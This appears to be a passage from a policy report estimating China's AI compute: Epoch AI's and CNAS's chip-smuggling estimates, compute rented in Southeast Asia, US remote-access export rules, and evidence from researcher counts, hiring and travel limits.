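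The 25% detection rate is based partly on rates for other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip diversion also involves false paperwork. It adds that catching a repeat offender once can expose years of earlier shipments. This is sensible reasoning by analogy, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. The rate is probably lower for recent shipments, because most export investigations take years to become public.

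Epoch AI's other corrections lower the estimate. At the middle of its ranges, about 106,000 H100e from Supermicro and 55,000 from Megaspeed reached China. Adding the 30,000 from smaller cases gives 191,000. Epoch AI also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate, which reduces the total to 153,000. Dividing by a detection rate of 25% then gives roughly 610,000. Epoch AI's full calculation is a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain quantity and works out the total. The median result was 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

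In principle, investigators could measure the detection rate directly by reading the serial numbers on a random sample of smuggled servers in China and checking how many match shipments from known cases. If a quarter matched, the known cases would cover about a quarter of the whole flow. Nobody has published such a sample. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in about three months of 2025. The newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro products, but Epoch AI can't even tell how much that flow overlaps with the Supermicro case.

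### Sellers inside China

Selling export-controlled chips is legal within China, so dealers advertise openly and reporters can talk to them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and contacted 25. The next month the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. One seller said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

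Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, about a fourfold range, and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller, almost a sixtyfold range, so most of the uncertainty comes from sales per seller. With 75 sellers moving about 1,600 chips each, near the middle of both ranges, the total would be 120,000 chips a year. But a few very large dealers could easily double that. One of them, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of hardware while the H20 was banned in 2025.

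The uncertainty in the total also depends on how sellers' volumes vary together. Treating each seller's volume as independent would make the total look much more certain than it is, because high and low values would mostly cancel. Nothing would cancel if every seller sold the same unknown amount. Epoch AI chose a compromise in which each seller has its own volume but all of them share good and bad years.

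Some end users arrange the smuggling themselves, so their chips never reach these dealers. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82% of the flow and scales up its estimate to cover the rest. Its resale estimate through 2025 is 700,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### The combined estimate

Epoch AI's combined estimate is that 660,000 H100e were smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This is closer to the resale figure, even though Epoch AI gave the diversion estimate more weight, because Epoch AI averaged pairs of random draws, one from each estimate. Both estimates have a small chance of being extremely high, and one extreme draw is enough to pull up a pair's average.

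Averaging the two estimates also narrowed the interval. The published range is almost exactly what independent errors would produce. The evidence behind the estimates is mostly independent, since the five cases that appear in both lists make up only about 3% of the alleged diversion total. But a wrong guess about which chip models smugglers favored could make both estimates too high or both too low. If an analyst instead assumed that only one estimate was right, with even odds for each, the 90% interval would run from about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

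Either interval leaves it unclear how much of China's computing power came from smuggled chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e legally or from domestic factories by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would therefore have made up about 20% of the country's computing power at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a third at the median, and more than half at the top. These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies legally use in data centers abroad.

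### Two earlier estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled small shipments through shell companies and larger ones through cloud companies acting as fronts. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk used CNAS's figure to project the 2025 total. Epoch AI dates Zakaria's estimate to April 2025, two months before CNAS published its report, so either he had early access to CNAS's model or the date is wrong.

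Epoch AI's comparison gives these medians:

| | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 |
| 2024, H100e | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025, chips | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 |
| 2025, H100e | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |

For 2025, Epoch AI's estimate is 30% higher in chips but 54% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the smuggled chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. Analysts who agree on the number of chips could still disagree about computing power if they assume a different mix of chips.

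The three estimates are much less independent than they look. ChinaTalk's starts from CNAS's, and Epoch AI took its ranges for sellers and sales in 2024 from CNAS. Any mistake in CNAS's reading of a few press reports would therefore affect all three. Only Epoch AI's list of diversion cases, most of which became public after CNAS's estimate, is largely new evidence.

CNAS made one separate check, a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for banned chips. Where sellers gave their stock, listings averaged about 1,200 chips for whole servers and 400 for single cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers may advertise the same servers, or advertise servers they only hope to obtain. Stock on one day also isn't the same as sales over a year, so the similarity to 140,000 is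 weak support for that estimate.

### New evidence in 2026

Much of the evidence since Epoch AI's April estimate concerns Megaspeed. The largest claim is The Information's November report (relayed in Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*) that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, had helped move 240,000 banned chips, mostly H100s and H200s, into China through a network of companies. That would be more than twice what Epoch AI attributed to Megaspeed, measured in H100 equivalents.

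The claim that the network moved 240,000 processors into China is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 per processor, so the $7.5 billion in the headline would buy about 220,000. Nvidia had found 86,000 of Megaspeed's processors in place outside China. If the network did move 240,000 into China, it must have bought many more than the headline figure covers.

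Even if the claim is correct, an analyst shouldn't add those chips to Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI had already assumed that most smuggling was undetected, and its median includes nearly 400,000 H100e beyond the alleged cases. New cases from 2024 and 2025 are mostly already included in that amount. They raise the detection rate as well as the number of known chips, so dividing the new number of known chips by the old detection rate of 25% would count much of the same smuggling twice.

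Other reports have better evidence of where the chips are, but for far fewer chips. Bloomberg found Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Shuoyao had pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300s as security for the loan. Shuoyao says its ties with Megaspeed are limited to ordinary business. A borrower has little reason to invent collateral that a lender can inspect, so the pledge is unusually good evidence that banned hardware is in China, but a standard GB300 rack holds only 72 processors.

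Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals, worth about $13.3 billion. In *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that this sum includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals. Reuters couldn't establish which deals went through, and found nothing in the documents to show that hardware had reached China. The total therefore can't be converted into a count of chips delivered or smuggled.

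The US government has acted on suspicion rather than proof. On November 23 it put Megaspeed and six other companies, including a subsidiary of Alibaba, on its Entity List, which makes exports to them almost impossible. It cited a risk of diversion, and Prokerala's *US curbs exports to Megaspeed, Alibaba unit* (2026) notes that the listing is not a conviction. Alibaba denies that its subsidiary diverted any restricted chips. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), issued a week earlier, announced no charges against Megaspeed. It did cite six other investigations under the current administration that had led to smuggling charges against 17 defendants, as 黃 (2026) reported in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*.

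Enforcement may also change the flow of smuggled chips. Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop shipments to Southeast Asia, according to GameBusiness.jp's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業* (2026). That would close the route used in the two largest cases, although smugglers could move to another region.

More enforcement would also make smuggling look bigger. Gerut reports that the administration has asked for enough money to double the export-control workforce in the 2027 fiscal year. If that raised the detection rate from 25% to 50% while smuggling stayed the same, the number of chips in known cases would double. An observer who relied on those cases would wrongly conclude that China was getting twice as many smuggled chips.

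## Compute built or rented abroad

Chinese developers can rent chips in Malaysia or Thailand and use them over the internet. A satellite survey of Chinese territory would miss this compute, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. Any figure for "China's compute" therefore depends on whether the analyst counts chips rented abroad.

### Four counts for one country

A country's compute can mean the chips within its borders, the chips its companies own, the chips they rent, or the chips the country could still use in a crisis. The table shows all four for an invented country whose companies use 150,000 identical chips.

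| Where the chips are and who owns them | On its soil | Owned | Rented | Usable in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At home, its own companies | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| At home, a foreign cloud company | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Abroad, its own companies | 0 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Abroad, foreign companies | 0 | 0 | 70,000 | 0 |
| Total | 60,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 | 50,000 |

An analyst who counts only the chips on the country's soil will find 40% of the chips its companies can use today. The crisis figure is the least certain because it depends on what others do. The table assumes that foreign governments cut off everything abroad and that the foreign cloud company locks its machines remotely. If a friendly neighbor left the 20,000 company-owned chips running, the total would be 70,000. If the country also seized the cloud company's machines and got them working, the total would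 be 80,000.

An analyst needs the full 150,000 to forecast next year's models, but the last column is more useful for judging how the country would fare in a long confrontation. Adding up several countries' totals can also count the same chip three times. An American-owned chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents could be counted for Malaysia by location, for the United States by ownership and for China by use.

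### How rental works

A customer signs a contract, receives login details and connects to the servers over an encrypted link. It uploads its code and training data, runs the job and downloads the finished model. Large customers may reserve a whole cluster for months or years. One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may resell time on them to the developer.

A satellite image can show how much power a data center can use, but not who is using its computers. The tenant's identity is in contracts, invoices and network traffic. Intercepted traffic would be of limited help, because encryption hides the content and a tenant can route its connection through a third country. The training data and the model are also small enough to carry on hard drives. A training set of 15 trillion word fragments, at about four bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, and a model with a trillion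 parameters takes up one terabyte if each parameter is one byte.

Business records can reveal connections that images can't. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), company filings in Singapore show that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian firm with ties to Megaspeed, received financing from Apex Enterprise Solutions, which belongs to Alibaba. The filings are good evidence of a business relationship, but they don't show that Alibaba used any particular chips.

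### Nusajaya and other sites in Southeast Asia

DayOne Nusajaya, in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, is the fifth-largest AI data center in Epoch AI's database, with 473 MW of IT power. It is named after the data center company DayOne. If it were full of H100s, it would hold about 340,000. With as much computing power per megawatt as Colossus 2, it would have about 560,000 H100e, four to seven times as much as Huawei's campus at Horinger, depending on which of the two figures is right.

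Epoch AI's names for American sites often identify the user as well as the owner. Oracle owns "OpenAI Stargate Abilene", and Amazon owns "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle". Epoch AI's overview of the largest sites names no tenant for Nusajaya or for DayOne's other listed Malaysian site, Kempas, so an analyst can't assign Nusajaya's compute to China, or to anyone else, from that listing. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and a site of Nusajaya's size with only Chinese tenants would add 18 to 30% to that.

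Public evidence that Chinese companies rent chips in Southeast Asia is much stronger than evidence of where those chips are or how many they rent. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in the region, including in Malaysia. Nvidia counted about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, which gives some idea of the scale but not of the share that served Chinese customers.

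The evidence about Thailand is weaker. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which scored close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest systems on benchmarks. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips remotely through a party in Thailand. The official didn't name that party, so outsiders can't match the accusation to a building.

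Spending plans also give a sense of the scale. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to one source in AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). That would buy about 130,000 processors at the roughly $34,000 each that Megaspeed paid. The estimate is rough because Tencent may have meant to spend some of the money on rent or other hardware. Alibaba planned to spend more than Tencent overseas. Budgets of this size still suggest that the largest companies were planning for on the order of 100,000 chips each.

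### Who runs data centers outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues examined who operates data centers outside the United States in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026). In 2024 they asked an AI search tool about projects in each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and reviewed all the data themselves. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. Most projects don't disclose their chips, so the researchers used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity.

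| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | about 0% | about 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues wanted to know how much of the world's compute the US government could claim legal authority over. They took an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of global capacity is on US soil and added the American-operated share of the rest:

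$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

The 76% result is very uncertain. It would be 93% if American companies also ran every project without an identified operator. But 76% could also be too high, because some governments deliberately underreport their projects and the data on China are especially thin. The title of Synergy's report suggests that its 54% covers only *hyperscale* data centers, the very large ones that mostly belong to big cloud companies.

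The review could lead someone to badly underestimate China's compute abroad, because it records the operators of AI projects rather than their tenants. Chinese companies operated almost none of the projects by value, but a Chinese developer renting from a Malaysian or American company wouldn't appear in the review. AsiaOne describes renting overseas as a "crucial workaround" for Chinese developers. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss two years of construction.

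### US rules on remote access

For most of this period, US export controls covered shipping a chip to China but not renting a Chinese company access to a chip in another country. The Commerce Department decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In August 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security began listing the countries where Chinese companies used chips remotely. Stanciuc noted that the Bureau's powers were designed for physical goods, and that it was unclear whether they extended to cloud services.

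A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. It applies to the chips rather than the rental service, which may avoid that legal problem. Exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center that takes on such customers after receiving its chips also needs a license. The Bureau will decide applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

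"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000 at 8 bits, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. These would use about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the minimum that satellites can reliably detect. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, they could complete a training run of about $2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a fifth of the size Wasil and colleagues gave for the most powerful systems of 2024.

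The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones that share work over a network. A developer could rent 700 chips from each of ten unrelated data centers and stay below the threshold at each one. But if the developer connected them to train one model, they might count as linked.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, so as of early December the rule has not yet forced them to drop those customers. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed. The public can comment until January 19, and the Bureau could still change the details.

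Congress has considered going further. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, and it was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, according to AsiaOne. The Cloud Security Act, which two House members introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to the news agency IANS in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

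### What identity checks would reveal

The November rule requires data centers to investigate their customers and any Chinese company that indirectly owns or controls those customers. US rules already required similar checks inside China, where a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register requires the final recipient of licensed chips to screen its customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

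An honest check would reveal the tenant's legal name, its parent company, how much computing it rents and for how long. Washington could learn some of this, which satellite images don't show, from license applications. Beijing has no comparable way to learn who rents chips from American companies, because foreign data centers need Chinese chips much less.

The checks would still miss a good deal. A reseller may conceal its own customers. An ownership check may not catch other financial ties. For example, if Apex's financing of Speedmatrix was a loan, it gave Alibaba no ownership. Knowing a tenant's name also isn't enough to tell whether the tenant is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. And the checks would miss a developer that queries a rival's model through an ordinary cloud account, perhaps to train its own model on the answers, because that developer isn't renting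 chips.

Using the information to refuse licenses would also leave American observers with less of it. If Chinese companies lose their rented chips, they will want more domestic and smuggled ones, which are harder for American observers to count. AsiaOne reported that traders in China, expecting a crackdown, were already stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips the week before the rule appeared.

### What remains after access ends

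Rented compute looks easy to take away, and the first weeks of the November rule partly support this. The Chinese developer Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next flagship model, according to AsiaOne, and Moonshot warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. If that time depended only on computing power, such a delay would mean Moonshot was losing at least half of its compute. Other things also slow a release, so this is only a rough guide to how much Moonshot relies on foreign data centers. The disruption began well before the February deadline, perhaps because some providers withdrew early or because developers had been counting on capacity they hadn't yet secured.

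But chips abroad keep working when relations turn hostile unless someone cuts off access, and several governments may claim authority over the same data center. The host country has authority over its territory, the operator's home country over the company, and the United States controls the supply of new chips. Richardson and colleagues point out that a legal claim gives a government real control only if the government can enforce it or the company cooperates. Under the November rule, an existing data center that keeps its Chinese customers without a license risks "future export restrictions". An owner that already has all the chips it needs might accept that risk. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were still waiting in early December to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule before deciding how much spending to move to Chinese chips.

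War can cut off foreign compute much faster, including for American companies. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes interrupted power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Under agreements announced in 2025, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could host some of the most advanced American computing clusters. A Chinese analyst estimating how much compute the United States could use in a crisis would have good reason to discount those sites.

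Trained models are much harder to take away. A one-terabyte model takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and once its owner has a copy at home, closing the foreign data center doesn't remove it. Moonshot has also published Kimi K3 for anyone to download, so it would remain available whatever happened in Thailand. Developers also keep their code, their data and what they learned from failed experiments. They could resume an interrupted training run if they had copied out a recent saved version, though moving it from Nvidia chips to Huawei's would mean adapting the software.

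They lose the computing power to train new models and to run their existing ones for large numbers of users. Chinese chips can't quickly fill the gap, and three of AsiaOne's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. TSMC had also suspended some orders for advanced chips from Chinese designers.

An observer should therefore count rented chips when explaining how a rival trained its current models, but subtract those the rival could lose when forecasting what it can train next. In the invented country, a model trained on all 150,000 chips the month before a crisis would be just as capable the month after, but training another of the same size on the remaining 50,000 chips would take three times as long.

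## Researchers, hiring and career moves

A developer that loses its rented chips still has its researchers. Many publish under their own names and list their employers online, so outsiders can follow their careers. An observer can use these records to estimate how large a team is, what its members specialize in and where they trained. If a company that used to hire language specialists starts hiring roboticists, it is probably changing its research focus.

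A *stock* is the number of researchers in a place at one time, and a *flow* is the number who move between places over a period. A *disappearance* is a known researcher's sudden, unexplained absence from public life. Each is evidence of something different. For instance, a country's stock can grow quickly with almost no flow from abroad if its universities produce enough graduates who stay.

### Where top researchers work

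Most studies of the stock of AI researchers count people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a large and selective AI conference. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) treats them as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers and uses the country of their first degree as their country of origin. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) describes the latest count, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of the think tank Carnegie China. The 2025 conference had 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the full careers of more than 10,000 of them, using histories that those authors had entered on the conference's submission site.

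The Economist made a separate count for 2025 from a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) gives the figures from the two earlier trackers.

| Conference | Working in the US | Working in China | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59% | 11% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| 2022 | 42% | 28% | Sheehan and Zhuang |
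| 2022 | 46% | 27% | Carnegie China, in Stan |
| 2025 | 32% | 37% | The Economist |
| 2025 | 34% | 41% | Carnegie China, in Stan |

The two counts for 2022 differ by four percentage points on the US share, so a difference in method alone could produce a change of that size. The shift between 2022 and 2025 is much larger, and China is ahead in both 2025 counts.

The United States may have gained researchers even as its share fell, because the conference more than doubled in size over those three years. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives Carnegie China's exact shares. If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, the American group grew by about 60% while the Chinese group more than tripled.

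The bigger problem is that these studies count only people who publish. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need conference papers to win promotion, while leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. The top three workplaces in Carnegie China's ranking are now universities, whereas Google ranked first in 2022. Google may have lost researchers, or its researchers may have published less. The counts are therefore better evidence about a country's supply of trained people than about the teams building its best models.

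### Who stays and who returns

China's lead comes mainly from people who studied there. Half of the 2025 authors The Economist counted had a first degree from China, and 68% of those worked there, up from about a third in 2019. Authors who both studied and worked in China make up 34 percentage points of the country's 37% share. China recruits few foreigners. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one in China had come from the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026).

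To measure the flow back to China, Sheehan and Zhuang took 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and looked up where they were six years later. They found 87 still in the United States, ten in China and three elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true share who went to China could plausibly be between 5% and 18%.

The Economist's figure is higher. It reports that 28% of Chinese authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12% in 2019. The two results are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already working or studying in the United States in 2019, while The Economist's group also includes younger people who went home straight after their degrees.

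Even a few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Yet he adds no more to a count of returnees than someone who took a teaching job.

### DeepSeek's authors

In June 2026 the Hoover Institution updated Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart's study of the people who write DeepSeek's papers. The first version, in 2025, covered 223 authors of five papers. The update covers 356 authors of seven, including the April 2026 paper on DeepSeek's V4 model. Thirty-one people are listed on all seven papers. This is good evidence that the company has kept its most experienced staff, and it gives observers a list of people whose departure would matter.

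Johnston and Zegart found that 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. They had no affiliation data for the other 85, so the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

The Hoover study also found that 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and concluded that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The figure only weakly supports that conclusion, because everyone in the sample had contributed to a Chinese company's papers. The sample excluded researchers who stayed in America and never worked with DeepSeek. Sheehan and Zhuang avoided this problem by choosing their sample before anyone had moved, and only 10% of their group went to China. The Hoover study helps show where DeepSeek's know-how came from, but it can't measure how many researchers America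 loses.

The study's pool of 356 authors accumulated over several years, so it isn't the number of people DeepSeek employs today. Their median number of citations rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's own recent papers. The median could have risen because the work became better known, even if the researchers were no more skilled than before.

### Hires and job advertisements

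Tencent's recent hires show how researchers' specialties can reveal a company's plans. In December 2025 it made Vinces Yao, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. Caixin Global's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026) describes Yao's main task as leading research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build products on. In July 2026 Tencent hired Tian Yonglong, also from OpenAI, to work on models that handle both images and text, according to Yicai Global's *China's Tencent Hires Second Former OpenAI Researcher to LLM Department, Source Says*.

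Tencent also hired about 30 of the nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's Seed laboratory over the past year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). The hires included the former head of Seed's visual AI platform and a leading researcher on visual models, who now runs Tencent's team for models that combine several kinds of data. This is strong evidence that Tencent is building its own large models and wants them to handle images, but much weaker evidence of how good those models will be.

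Moves between Chinese companies don't change the country's total number of researchers. ChinaTechNews reports more than 100 senior departures from the largest internet companies in a year, but some of those people joined direct rivals. One recruiter said only about a dozen Chinese companies could still afford heavy pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. If that is right, observers can focus on those companies, but it is one person's impression of the market.

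Reported pay is a poor measure of a researcher's importance. ChinaTechNews puts top pay packages at 20 million yuan a year. *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) cites a report that Guo Daya could average 100 million yuan a year after moving to ByteDance. That figure comes from unnamed sources and depends on the value of stock options.

Job advertisements are often more useful for tracking facilities than for tracking research. Companies can approach famous scientists privately, but they need to advertise to hire many technicians, as DeepSeek did when it sought data center staff in Ulanqab. An advertisement reveals less when companies have many other reasons to post it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of companies planning a very large training run advertise for machine-learning engineers, but so do 75% of companies with no such plan. The likelihood ratio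 is only 1.2. If 40% of companies planning such a run and 4% of the others advertise for people who have kept 10,000 chips working on one job, the ratio is 10.

A raw count of job advertisements can be misleading because companies may post the same job on several sites or leave old notices up. An analyst can reduce these errors by removing duplicates and comparing each company's count with its own earlier counts.

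### Travel limits and what they could mean

China began limiting foreign travel by DeepSeek's staff in early 2026 and then extended the controls to other private companies. Senior researchers had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In May, Bloomberg's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people the government considers strategically important needed official approval to go abroad. By late September some executives' spouses and children needed it too, even for short trips, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026). All these stories rely on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, so they don't confirm one another.

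Separate, published rules took effect on September 15. They allow exit bans on people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said outsiders would learn only from actual cases how broadly Beijing applies the rules.

The limits could mean that Beijing is hiding a secret project, or that it fears foreigners will recruit its experts as employees or spies. They could also be the ordinary way China treats people it considers strategic.

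The timing of the restrictions is the best evidence that they stem from fear of recruitment. InternetUA reports that officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought the Chinese AI company Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later ordered Meta to undo. Restricting families' travel also fits this explanation, because someone whose children are at home is more likely to come back. There is also good evidence for ordinary control, since China already restricted travel by nuclear scientists, senior researchers at public institutions and executives of state companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval*.

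Secrecy about one project explains the pattern less well, since the limits cover well-known founders at many companies. A secret project is still possible, because broad limits would help to disguise narrower ones. A sudden ban on a few dozen people with the same specialty, whose papers stopped at the same time, would be much better evidence of one.

The limits will also distort future counts of moves. If fewer senior researchers leave China in 2027, the limits may be the reason, so the drop wouldn't show that Chinese laboratories have become more attractive. Some younger researchers may also leave sooner, before they become important enough to need permission.

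### When a researcher disappears

One researcher's disappearance is weak evidence of a secret project. Illness, a dispute with an employer, an arrest or a new company that hasn't been announced yet could all look the same from outside.

Travel limits make absences even less informative. Suppose 90% of senior researchers on secret projects miss foreign conferences, compared with 30% of other senior researchers. An absence then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the new limits raise the 30% to 75%, the ratio falls to 1.2.

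Groups of researchers are more revealing than individuals. If an observer follows 1,000 researchers and about 20 drop out of sight in a normal year, chance alone could easily make that number 12 or 28. A secret project that took five people from the group would go unnoticed, but one that took 50 would stand out, especially if they had all worked on the same problem. The observer needs several years of records to know what a normal year looks like, and has to start collecting them before anything suspicious happens.

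### Why headcount is a weak guide

Even an accurate headcount reveals little about capability. The Economist counted 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including marketing and design staff, while DeepSeek's seven papers list 356 authors in total. The two counts follow different rules about whom to include, so comparing them doesn't show the relative size of the teams, let alone the quality of the models.

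Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. A hypothetical laboratory with 200 researchers and 100,000 chips has 500 chips per researcher, while one with 1,000 researchers and 20,000 chips has only 20. The smaller team could well make faster progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that researchers need large tests as well as small ones because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale. But it adds that nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of chips slows frontier research.

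As AI systems take over more of the work, headcount becomes even less informative. A laboratory that stops hiring may be running out of money, or it may have automated the jobs it used to advertise. An observer could better judge which by checking whether the laboratory is buying more chips and still releasing better models. Hiring data would be most useful for comparing two laboratories with similar access to chips and similar use of AI in their research, because the number and skill of their people would then explain more of the difference between them.

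### Monitoring employment to find undeclared projects

Some proposals for international AI agreements would monitor where researchers work to find secret projects. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, of which six include satellite surveillance, five include whistleblower protection, and only two include monitoring researchers' employment. Those two have the same lead author, Aaron Scher, so the idea has less independent support than the count might suggest.

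Watching people can be useful because important research can use very little hardware. Scher cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s to develop. No satellite could find a cluster that small. The number of people with the right skills is also limited. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate, within a range from thousands (counting only technical staff at frontier companies) to tens of millions (counting every software engineer).

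Monitors would try to account for each person's job and look into the cases they couldn't explain. Scher suggests using financial intelligence to detect hiring, and interviewing researchers and people close to them. Whistleblowers could receive rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also give inspectors the right to interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. A state without such an agreement would have to rely on public profiles, financial records and people willing to talk. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these methods for political repression.

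False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose monitors follow 30,000 researchers and can't account for 900 (3%) who are doing innocent work. If a secret project employs another 100, only one in ten of the researchers they can't account for works on it, and monitors would need other evidence, such as shared specialties or payments from the same source, to identify those who do. A government could also leave its secret researchers on an ordinary company's payroll, so their employment records would look normal.

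Monitoring employment also works only while projects need people. Scher expects AI systems to do a much larger share of AI research within several years. A covert project currently needs both experts and chips, but once AI can do the research, chips alone could be enough, and monitors could miss the project even if they accounted for every researcher in the country.

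## Papers, model releases and company statements

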